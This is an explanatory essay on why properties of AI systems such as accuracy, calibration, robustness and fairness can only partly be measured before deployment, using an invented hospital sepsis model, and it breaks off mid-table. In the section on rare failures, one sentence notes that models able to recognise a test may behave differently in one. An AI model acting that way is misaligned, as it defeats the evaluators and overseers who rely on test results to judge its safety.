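# Measuring AI Systems After Deployment: Properties That Cannot Be Assessed at Design Time

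## What design can settle and what has to be measured later

An AI system that learns from data gets much of its behaviour after its designers have finished their work. Design time is the period when they choose the system's purpose, architecture, training data and training method, before any trained model exists. A training algorithm then produces the model, which is used with people and cases that the designers may never have encountered. Post-deployment monitoring means checking how well the system performs and how it affects people once it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines such monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement made once a system is in at least partial working operation.

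Several properties people most want to know about, such as accuracy in use or fairness to patients, are still unknown when design ends. Some remain unknown for much longer than others.

### One hospital model, from design to use

A hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.) At design time, before there is anything to test, a team decides that the model will estimate each patient's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours, that it will learn from three years of the hospital's records, and that its inputs will be age, vital signs and blood tests.

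In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until the predicted risks fit past patients' recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The true outcome for each patient, sepsis or no sepsis, is the label. The team then tests the model on patient records held out of training. The results at release become the baseline for later comparison.

The hospital then deploys the model. It may begin with a silent period, in which the model scores current patients but nobody on the ward sees the scores, so they cannot yet affect anyone's care. After that, flags start to appear on nurses' screens.

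For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who build, audit or study AI systems. They sorted the causes of change after deployment into accidents (a hidden flaw in the data, a change in the outside world), updates such as retraining, and continual learning by design. The interviews date from 2022, and most systems the experts knew did not learn by themselves. Staff had to feed them new data by hand, and organisations often avoided doing so for fear of making the system worse. Freezing a model does not protect it against accidental causes, such as changes in the patients a medical model is used on.

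### Five properties

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts the standard definition of **accuracy** as closeness to the true answer. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 patients, of whom 100 developed sepsis. The model flags 80 of those 100 (80%) and 90 of the 900 who stayed well (10%). About 47% of the patients it flags developed sepsis, and 89% of its answers overall are correct. A model that never flagged anybody would score 90% while missing every case of sepsis, so a single accuracy figure is not very informative.

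**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which patients actually develop sepsis. Of all patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should develop it. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every risk it gives is twice the true one.

**Robustness** is a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances vary. NIST includes unanticipated uses among these circumstances, which makes robustness hard to test in advance.

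In the same NIST text, explainability concerns how a system arrives at an output, while interpretability concerns what the output means to someone using it for its intended purpose. For a nurse, the practical question is whether "breathing rate rising since noon" helps them decide what to do next.

**Fairness** has no single definition, and NIST does not try to supply one. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending in US criminal courts, illustrates the problem. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found a higher rate of false alarms among Black defendants, and the developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups.

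Both kinds of finding can be true of the same data. Suppose 30 of 100 older patients develop sepsis, and 10 of 100 younger ones do. The model flags 48 older patients, 24 of them correctly, and 16 younger patients, 8 of them correctly. In each group, half the flags are correct and the model catches 80% of the sepsis cases. But 24 of the 70 older patients without sepsis get a false alarm (34%), compared with 8 of the 90 younger ones (9%). The false alarm rates differ because sepsis is more common in the older group. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters, since measurement can't settle that question.

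| Property | Settled at design time | Measurable once a model exists | Measurable only in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The outcome to predict and the records to learn from | Hits and false alarms on held-out patients | Hits and false alarms on the patients who actually arrive |
| Calibration | Whether the system gives a probability at all | Fit between predicted and observed risk in held-out records | Whether that fit survives new patients and new treatments |
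| Robustness | The range of conditions the team plans for | Performance under simulated faults, or on another hospital's records | Performance under conditions nobody thought to simulate |
| Explainability | Whether a person can read the model | Whether explanations match the model's computation, and whether volunteers understand them | Whether explanations help busy staff decide better |
| Fairness | Which measure to apply, and to which groups | That measure, group by group, on held-out records | Whose care gets better or worse |

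### Why "only after deployment" is too strong

Vadlamani and colleagues write that "many of the most consequential behaviors of AI systems only emerge after deployment". This seems right for many behaviours, and they grant that tests before release catch some classes of failure. Looser versions of the claim, on which properties like accuracy can *only* be measured after deployment, conflate the end of design with the start of use. The trained model already exists between those two points, and the hospital can learn a lot from it.

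How much a test can show about a model depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because the test questions are only a sample. Some pairs of language models that NIST compared differed significantly on the fixed test but not across the wider population.

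The hospital's case works the same way. If a larger test set contained 400 patients with sepsis and the model caught 320 of them, its score on that set would be exactly 80%. For the population from which those patients came, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Neither figure is the accuracy the ward will get next winter. The interval allows for luck in which patients ended up in the test set, and makes no allowance for a change in the hospital. To get from there to next winter, the team has to assume that next winter's patients will resemble the old ones, and old records alone cannot confirm that. (There are also formal arguments about how far any test before release can go.)

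Effects on people are even harder to assess at design time. Held-out records from before deployment cannot contain them, because nobody had yet seen a flag. Suppose a flag prompts a nurse to call a doctor, the doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record will show a false alarm because acting on the prediction changed the outcome, which is called a performative effect.

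A data scientist interviewed by Brecker and colleagues recalled a health system that detected certain illnesses from the way people walked. It did well in testing but was later used on a person with a rare illness that altered their movement in a different way. The developers at first suspected a faulty sensor. This is one person's recollection and gives no error rates, but it illustrates why rare cases tend to surface late. The team could hardly have tested for an illness it had not thought of, and such patients take time to turn up.

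NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) takes a similarly moderate position, that laboratory measurements of risk can be informative before release but may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. NIST adds that an organisation deploying somebody else's model may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. The sepsis model is an easy case because it has one purpose, which the hospital chose. Users of a general-purpose language model choose much of its purpose after release. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same models in very different ways.

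### What design does settle

Design can still settle some properties. For example, the team could require the model to be a points score that a nurse can check by hand. It might give two points for a breathing rate above some threshold and one for a high temperature. Training would set the thresholds and the points, but the design ensures that a person can read the whole rule, so this doesn't need to be measured later.

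A readable model may predict less accurately. NIST lists predictive accuracy against interpretability among the trade-offs that organisations might face, and the hospital could check whether it faces this one by training both kinds of model and comparing them on held-out patients. According to Brecker and colleagues' interviewees, organisations prefer rule-based or probabilistic systems to neural networks because staff can see what such a system has learned and how it changes, and they often put reliability ahead of a possible gain in performance. The hospital can find out whether a readable score leads to better decisions at three in the morning only once the system is in use.

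Design also settles how much the hospital can find out later. If the software does not store each score with its time and model version, nobody can reconstruct what the ward was told. If the hospital cannot switch the flags off for some patients, a clean comparison with ordinary care becomes much harder.

### No specification to check against

The same hospital probably has a dose calculator, which multiplies a patient's weight by a published figure. A tester can work out the right answer on paper and check whether the program gives it. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied IBM's programming process, called such software an S-program. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a digest of Lehman's 1980 paper, explains that an S-program's function follows from a formal specification.

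The sepsis model has no published figure to check its output against. The team wrote the training code and can test it like any other code, but nobody specified that a 71-year-old with a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.2 has a 23% risk. That number came from the records. A tester can confirm that the model outputs 23%, but can check whether the figure is correct only by looking at what happens to many similar patients. Brecker and colleagues list the lack of a precise definition of intended behaviour as a standing problem in AI assessment. Vadlamani and colleagues find this problem worse for safety than for fairness, where regulators have written at least some numerical rules.

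Lehman thought that most industrial programs lacked a complete specification too, so the contrast with ordinary software is easy to overstate. Godfrey (2013) recounts that Lehman respected the ideal of proving a program correct but found it impractical for the software he had observed at IBM. His solution was to keep dividing a large program into parts until each was small enough to specify. A neural network does not divide this way, because nobody designed its weights as separate parts with separate functions. The team can still specify some of the model's behaviour, for example that the risk must lie between 0 and 1 or that a missing temperature must trigger a warning. But a model could satisfy every such rule and still predict sepsis poorly.

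### How the cases move away from the training data

If past outcomes are the only yardstick, it matters a great deal whether new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a team trained or tested a model and the cases it meets in use. Drift is shift, or a change in performance, that develops over time. Write *x* for a patient's inputs and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways,

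P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y),

and the standard kinds of shift correspond to which factor changes.

*A shift in inputs* (covariate shift) changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Suppose the hospital opens a ward for very old patients. Any given combination of age, pulse and blood results carries the same risk as before, but the training records included few patients like these, so the model's estimates for them are poor.

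*A shift in how common each outcome is* (label shift) changes P(y) but not P(x | y). For example, better hygiene cuts the share of patients who develop sepsis from 10% to 2%, while those who do develop it look the same as before. The model still catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, that now means 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 47% to 14%. Calibration also worsens. A score of 50% now corresponds to a true risk of about 16%, because the odds are multiplied by the ratio of the new base odds (2 to 98) to the old (10 to 90).

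*Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a new protocol might have doctors give antibiotics at the first sign of fever. The same temperature and pulse that used to precede sepsis would then often precede recovery, but the sepsis model would still predict the old risk.

The hospital can detect a change in inputs as soon as the new patients arrive, without any labels. But a change in the relation can leave the inputs looking normal, and then staff will find it only by comparing predictions with outcomes. Real episodes tend to involve both kinds of change. Brecker and colleagues cite the grocery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped.

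### Two older versions of the idea

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the worry that people learn about a technology too late. Early on, when a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The sepsis model has a small version of this problem. Redefining the outcome takes an afternoon at design time, but two years later the hospital may have arranged its night staffing around the model's flags.

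Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read Collingridge's proposals for getting around it, which include keeping several options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and making decisions easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), likewise note that Collingridge criticised his own dilemma, and they question its assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than he did. The dilemma looks milder for a single model than for a whole technology, since a hospital can restore last month's version overnight, although it would find it harder to restore last year's working habits.

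Lehman distinguished S-programs from E-programs, which carry out a human activity and so become part of the world they model. Between 1974 and 1996 he formulated eight laws of software evolution for E-programs, two of which bear directly on monitoring. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) restates the law of continuing change, which holds that an E-program in use must be continually adapted or become progressively less satisfactory. The law of declining quality holds that users will perceive an E-program as getting worse unless its maintainers keep adapting it to its changing surroundings.

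His explanation applies almost unchanged to learned models. Every program is built on assumptions about its surroundings. As the surroundings change, partly because people have started using the program, more of those assumptions become false. Programmers can write down some of their assumptions, but the sepsis model's are implicit in three years of records, and nobody has a list of them.

Lehman had limited evidence for what he called laws. He conceded that he had studied only about five systems, with some twenty data points in the best case, and that the laws did not come from statistical models. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997) studied a newer financial transaction program. They reported that the results supported the laws, then weakened the claim to say that the results did "not contradict" them.

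## Theoretical limits on what tests before release can show

Lehman generalised from a handful of programs, whereas other researchers have started from stated assumptions and derived limits on what a test before release can reveal about a model in use. The four arguments that matter most for monitoring deal with outcomes nobody has observed yet, models that score the same on a test but behave differently afterwards, predictions that change what they predict, and failures too rare to appear in a test. All four leave room for useful testing, and how far each applies in a given case depends largely on whether its assumptions hold.

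### Outcomes nobody has seen yet

Call the trained model f. Let S be the distribution of cases that supplied the test set, and T the distribution of cases the model meets in use. The expected error under each is the probability that the model gets a randomly drawn case wrong:

error_S(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from S

error_T(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from T

A held-out test estimates the first quantity. The hospital with the sepsis model cares about the second.

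On its test set of 1,000 patients, the sepsis model flagged 170 people, 80 of whom developed sepsis, and missed another 20 who did. Suppose that next winter 1,000 patients arrive whose ages, vital signs and blood results exactly match those of the test patients. The model will flag the same 170. If nothing else has changed, 80 of them will develop sepsis, and the model will classify 89% of patients correctly. But if a new virus causes the same fever and fast pulse and seldom leads to sepsis, only 20 of the 170 might develop it. Accuracy would then drop to 83%, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 47% to 12%. The model's inputs and outputs are identical in both cases, so the hospital can't tell them apart until it learns what happened to the patients.

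Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that the tester has complete knowledge of the test distribution, including its labels, and of the inputs in use, which is more than any real tester has. Even then, the tester can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation P(y | x) between inputs and outcomes.

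To prove this, suppose two relations remain possible and they disagree about some inputs. A classifier could answer "no sepsis" wherever the first relation gives the higher risk and "sepsis" wherever it gives the lower risk. It would make more errors under the first relation than under the second, but the tester would have the same information in both cases. The possible relations might all happen to give the same accuracy for a particular model, but there is no general reason to expect that.

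The tester can correct the estimate under certain assumptions about what has changed, but has to know which of them holds. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the test data cover every kind of case that appears in use, the tester can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, the tester can reweight the test cases by outcome in a similar way.

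Suppose the sepsis model starts flagging 310 patients in every 1,000 instead of 170, and, for simplicity, treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as the whole input. If a flag carries the same risk as before, 47% of flags are still correct and the accuracy is about 82%. If instead sepsis has become more common and septic patients look the same as before, its rate must have risen from 10% to 30%. Then 77% of flags are correct and the accuracy is 87%. The flag counts fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues give a continuous version of this example and conclude that any method that is right under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

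*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) had already given negative results for the related problem of learning a good model for new conditions without labels from them. It examines three assumptions: that the inputs look similar in the two settings, that some available classifier does well in both, and that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any learning algorithm. The paper also gives pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training examples greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other.

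This is consistent with the claim that reweighting works when only the inputs have shifted, because Garg and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both input distributions, while the learner that Ben-David and colleagues study has only samples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Most of those samples can be unlabelled, however, which makes them easier to collect.

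Before release, the hospital is worse off than any of these theorems suppose, because next winter's inputs don't exist yet either. (After release it can estimate accuracy without labels by several methods, all of which rest on assumptions of this kind.)

### Models that tie on the test

The argument about unknown outcomes considers one model under different conditions in the world, while D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, consider different models with the same training data and test. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which of these models it returns depends on small arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the model's initial weights.

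Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β or D separately. Both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 48% in the second. Testing on more early data would not distinguish the two cases.

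D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in realistic systems. They trained each system several times with only trivial differences between runs, confirmed that the versions performed equally well on ordinary held-out data, and ran them on stress tests, which are cases chosen to probe a particular weakness.

| Task | Versions compared | Ordinary held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
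| Classifying photographs | 50, differing only in random seed | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100, from 5 pretraining runs of the language model BERT with 20 rounds of further training each | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of the model's gender associations with real employment figures: from 0.26 to 0.51 |
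| Detecting eye disease in retinal images | 10, differing only in the starting point of the last training stage | Little variation | A camera type absent from training: significantly more variation, and clearly different calibration in two versions examined |
| Predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records | 15, from 3 network designs with 5 seeds each | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision and recall score | Shifted times of day and fewer laboratory tests: lower and more scattered scores |
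| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 linear models using different but closely correlated genetic markers | Nearly equal among British participants | Performance among "non-British" participants only weakly related to it (rank correlation 0.135) |

The photograph experiment gives the clearest result of these, with 50 versions and a spread more than twenty times larger on the pixelated images. Other results are weaker. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, the spread was only about twice as large as on comparable ordinary photographs. For a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this. One skin type stood out (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. All these models are small by present standards, so the numbers may not carry over to current ones,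 although a larger photograph classifier the team tested showed the same problem.

Two of the kidney models differed only in their random seeds. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day in the records, each model changed its decisions about some patients, but mostly not the same ones. A supplier could have given a hospital either model with nearly the same reported score.

D'Amour and colleagues found all of these differences by testing, without waiting for deployment. Their experiments undermine the use of a good held-out score as evidence about conditions absent from the held-out data. A tester has to think of the unfamiliar camera before testing for it, and results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated. The researchers also argue that a stress test result applies to the individual trained model, not to its design or training method. A hospital that retrains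 its model every year therefore can't simply rely on last year's results.

In a preliminary experiment, removing the time stamps from the kidney model's inputs did not change its performance on ordinary held-out data. When many models perform equally well on such data, a team that knows what other properties it wants can often choose a model that has them without losing accuracy.

### Predictions that change the outcome

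Suppose the sepsis model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. Nurses act on the flags, and treatment prevents half of these 60 cases, so 30 of the flagged patients deteriorate. The observed precision, the share of flags followed by deterioration, is 30%, although the model was correct about 60 patients.

A much worse model at another hospital could produce the same outcome record for flagged patients as a good model whose alerts led to treatment that prevented 30 cases. If only 30 of the worse model's 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment helped none of them, its observed precision would also be 30%.

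Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe this downward bias for a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital. When clinicians arrange follow-up appointments mainly for high-risk patients, the raw precision comes out too low. The model can also distort the data used to evaluate it in other ways. For example, emergency staff may be more likely to readmit a patient the model has marked as high-risk. To measure the model's own performance, the hospital has to consider what would have happened to each patient with and without follow-up. It can assign follow-up at random or adjust for how likely clinicians were to arrange it. For some performance measures, this adjustment works only if comparable patients sometimes received no follow-up.

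A silent period before release would show the 60%, because nobody acts on hidden scores, but it could not show that the flags will help 30 people. That number depends on the nurses and the treatment as well as the model.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. They let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions. With a loss function ℓ that scores each error, the performative risk is

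PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with the case z drawn from D(θ).

A model's parameters θ determine its predictions and, once it is deployed, also influence the outcomes it is trying to predict. A test on old records captures only the first effect, because those outcomes were recorded before the model was deployed.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible fit to the data that arise from its own use:

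θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. To put numbers on their example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A model trained on data from before deployment predicts 70%, and a test on those data would find it perfectly calibrated. Once people act on the prediction, the true chance becomes 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and the chance moves to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the true chance.

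A stable prediction does not always have the lowest possible error. In this example, a prediction of about 83% would have a slightly lower squared error because it would push people towards an outcome that is easier to predict. It would also be miscalibrated, since the true chance would be only about 77%. A hospital model should not improve its score by influencing outcomes like this.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes to the model change the cases only slightly. Decision cutoffs can violate the second condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes the simplest failure. In a hospital version of it, staff treat everyone if the predicted risk is above 50%, and nobody deteriorates. If the predicted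 risk is 50% or lower, they treat nobody, and everyone deteriorates. No stable model exists, so retraining alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever. The paper also cites evidence of such jumps in Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted-risk cutoff for extra help.

Their own, more encouraging theorem shows that switching at random among the successive models produced by a suitable learning procedure approaches stability however people respond. But this guarantees only that no other single model would have fitted the resulting data better, not that anyone's health improved.

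In the sepsis example, acting on a prediction makes it look worse, but it can also make a prediction look better, which is arguably more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that decides to give radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted survival. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 in 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live another six months with or without treatment, while 40 in 100 patients with fast-growing tumours do so with treatment and 20 in 100 without it. The centre used to treat everybody, but now withholds treatment from the patients with fast-growing tumours, who were the only ones to benefit. Twenty more in every 100 of these patients die within six months, which widens the survival gap between the groups from 30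 to 50 percentage points, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before.

A proof for a simplified setting shows that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it can stay calibrated only if using it changed nothing. A drop in measured performance can therefore be a sign that the model is helping patients, and a hospital that withdraws a model because of such a drop may be withdrawing one that works.

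Retraining can then entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients above 10%. The patient dies without one, and the death enters the next round of training data, where it appears to confirm the prediction. A theoretical paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the truth. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a model can also satisfy a fairness criterion in training and then violate it once its predictions start to influence decisions.

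This argument applies only when somebody acts on the predictions and the action affects the outcome being measured. It applies to most models used to decide who gets treated, hired or lent money, but not to models that forecast rainfall.

### Failures too rare to turn up

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

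If a chatbot does something seriously harmful once in 10 million conversations on average, a test of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of catching it (1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095). A 95% chance would require around 30 million conversations. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the failure will happen about 10 times a day.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, and concerns self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.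 Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years. Strictly speaking, miles driven before a change to the driving software don't count toward the total for the new version.

These figures depend heavily on which failure is counted. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than most reporting schemes capture. They add that a count of failures means little without the exposure, because a system with more miles or users will have more failures even if it is no less reliable.

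The arithmetic holds only if trials are independent, they resemble real use, and somebody notices each failure. The assumption about real use is shaky for models that can recognise a test and may behave differently in one. Testers can also look for specific failures instead of sampling at random. If they suspect that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about one particular drug, they can ask about that drug a thousand times. They may well find the failure, but they still won't know how often real users will encounter it.

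### The case for testing on random samples

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) think that real guarantees about how AI systems function are achievable if they are statistical and apply to a precisely defined area of use. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, they complained that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act, and the standards bodies working alongside them, had come to regard such guarantees as unrealistic. Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company.

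Their proposal starts with a description of the application domain that is exact enough for an independent engineer to draw random cases from it. For the sepsis model, this might be every adult admitted to two named wards, with particular monitors and blood tests. The hospital would then derive minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis. After training, testers would draw fresh cases at random and check the model against those requirements. A fixed test set would not work, because information about it eventually leaks into training. If the hospital required the model to catch at least 75% of sepsis cases, the earlier result of 320 out of 400 would be enough, since its whole confidence interval lies above 75%.

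This is a good answer to the argument from unknown outcomes within the defined domain. The theorems of Garg and colleagues and of Ben David and colleagues apply when there are no labels from the conditions of use, and here the testers collect some. The remaining problem is that conditions can change over time. Nessler and colleagues expect the measured success rate to hold on average in future use under what they call mild conditions, one of which has to be that the future still matches the description of the domain. Testers in July cannot draw a random sample of next winter's patients, and a new virus might change the outcomes while the description stays the same.

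Random sampling also addresses the problem of underspecification for the particular model under test. The testers measure this model on the kinds of cases it will be used on, so it doesn't matter that training could have produced other models. If a tenth of the clinics in the domain use an unfamiliar camera, about a tenth of the test images will come from it. But an average over the domain can hide a poor result for a small group unless the requirements cover that group separately. A retrained model also needs a new test.

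Testing the model on random cases whose outcomes arose under ordinary care shows how well it predicts outcomes under that care. It does not measure performative effects, which are the changes in outcomes when nurses act on the model's flags. Nessler and colleagues compare their tests to randomised studies of medicines. A randomised study of the flags would measure these effects, but it would mean using the model with real patients, so it would no longer be a test before deployment.

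Nessler and colleagues concede that testing for rare failures with high confidence may require a very large number of independent cases, and that this is unavoidable for many applications. They allow testers to sample critical situations more heavily and correct for it afterwards, if precise mathematical arguments support the correction. This can considerably reduce the number of cases needed when testers know which situations are dangerous.

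### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof, made without sampling, that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a stated set.

Suppose the hospital uses a simple risk score that adds 0.02 for each beat of the pulse and 0.3 for each degree of temperature, and a patient's score is 0.5 above the threshold for a flag. The pulse reading may be off by up to 5 beats and the thermometer by up to 0.2 degrees. At worst, the score is too high by 0.02 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is less than 0.5, so no combination of errors within those limits can remove the flag. For a neural network, software can compute similar bounds layer by layer, but they tend to become too loose to be useful as networks get larger. Nessler and colleagues give such methods a modest role, mentioning model designs that favour robustness, and verification for special cases where somebody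 can write a formal specification.

Within the stated set, a certificate rules out even rare failures of the one kind it covers, including any caused by a combination of readings that would occur once in 10 million patients. It also helps with underspecification, since a team can check every retrained version and reject those that fail.

A proof that a model's answer stays the same across a set of inputs does not resolve unknown outcomes, because a stable answer can be wrong. If the patient in the example was never going to develop sepsis, the hospital has proved only that a thermometer error will not change the false alarm. The proof also does not cover performative effects, which depend on what nurses and doctors do with the flag. Finally, someone must specify the set of inputs in advance, which is easy for a thermometer with a known margin of error but much harder for a change that nobody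 has anticipated.

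## How a fixed model's performance and risks change over time

Theory shows that a model's performance can fall after release, but not whether or how fast it does in practice. Researchers study this by freezing a model and testing it on progressively later cases. Most use old, dated records so they don't have to wait years for new cases.

### How a dated-data experiment works

A researcher trains a model on records up to some date, freezes it, and tests it on each later period. The researcher runs the same tests on a second model that they keep updating.

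The second model is needed because a lower score on a single later test set does not show that the first model has gone out of date. Suppose the hospital's sepsis model, trained on records up to 2022, catches 80% of cases in 2022 and 72% in 2025. The model may be out of date, or the 2025 cases may be harder to spot, for instance because family doctors now treat the obvious ones. If a model trained on records up to 2024 also catches 72% in 2025, the older model's age does not explain the drop. If the newer model catches 79%, age explains about seven of the eight points. Testing on several later periods also makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual month.

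The way testers write questions can affect a model's score as much as the date of the source material. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading language models on questions drawn from research papers spanning 26 months. When a language model wrote the questions, scores did not fall for papers published after the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training text ends. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, scores were lower for papers published after the cutoffs. A drop at the cutoff can also mean that a model had memorised the older questions, in which case its scores on them were too high.

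The model also has to be frozen, which outsiders cannot check when it runs on a company's servers. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions several months later. They describe this as drift, but the company may have updated the model in between, and even an unchanged language model can answer differently from one run to the next. Experiments on old records avoid this problem, but they leave out performative effects because nobody acted on the predictions.

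### Can a model be prepared for the future?

*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a news-summarising model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later articles, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 30% higher. The updated model had presumably trained on more articles, so the gap may overstate the effect of age.

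Retraining large models is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper way to keep up. Could someone who has last year's weights and this year's weights work out a good set for next year? They tried three ways of doing this:

- averaging the weights of all past models
- shrinking the latest weights slightly, to make the model less confident
- extrapolating, which means continuing in the direction the weights last moved: θ(next) ≈ θ(now) + α · [θ(now) − θ(previous)]

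They also tested training on all data to date, three methods meant to make models robust across different groups of data, and two meant to stop models from forgetting old data. They used only past data to choose settings such as α, as a real developer would have to.

The data covered news articles from 2012 to 2016, US school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, news headlines from 2012 to 2018, research paper titles from 2007 to 2022 and satellite images from 2002 to 2017. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on each of the four classification tasks over the years after training.

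| Method | Gender from portraits, next 10 years | Topic of headlines, next 3 years | Subject of papers, next 6 years | Land use from satellite images, next 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model, unchanged | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Latest model, weights shrunk | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Trained on all data to date | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (limits forgetting) | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
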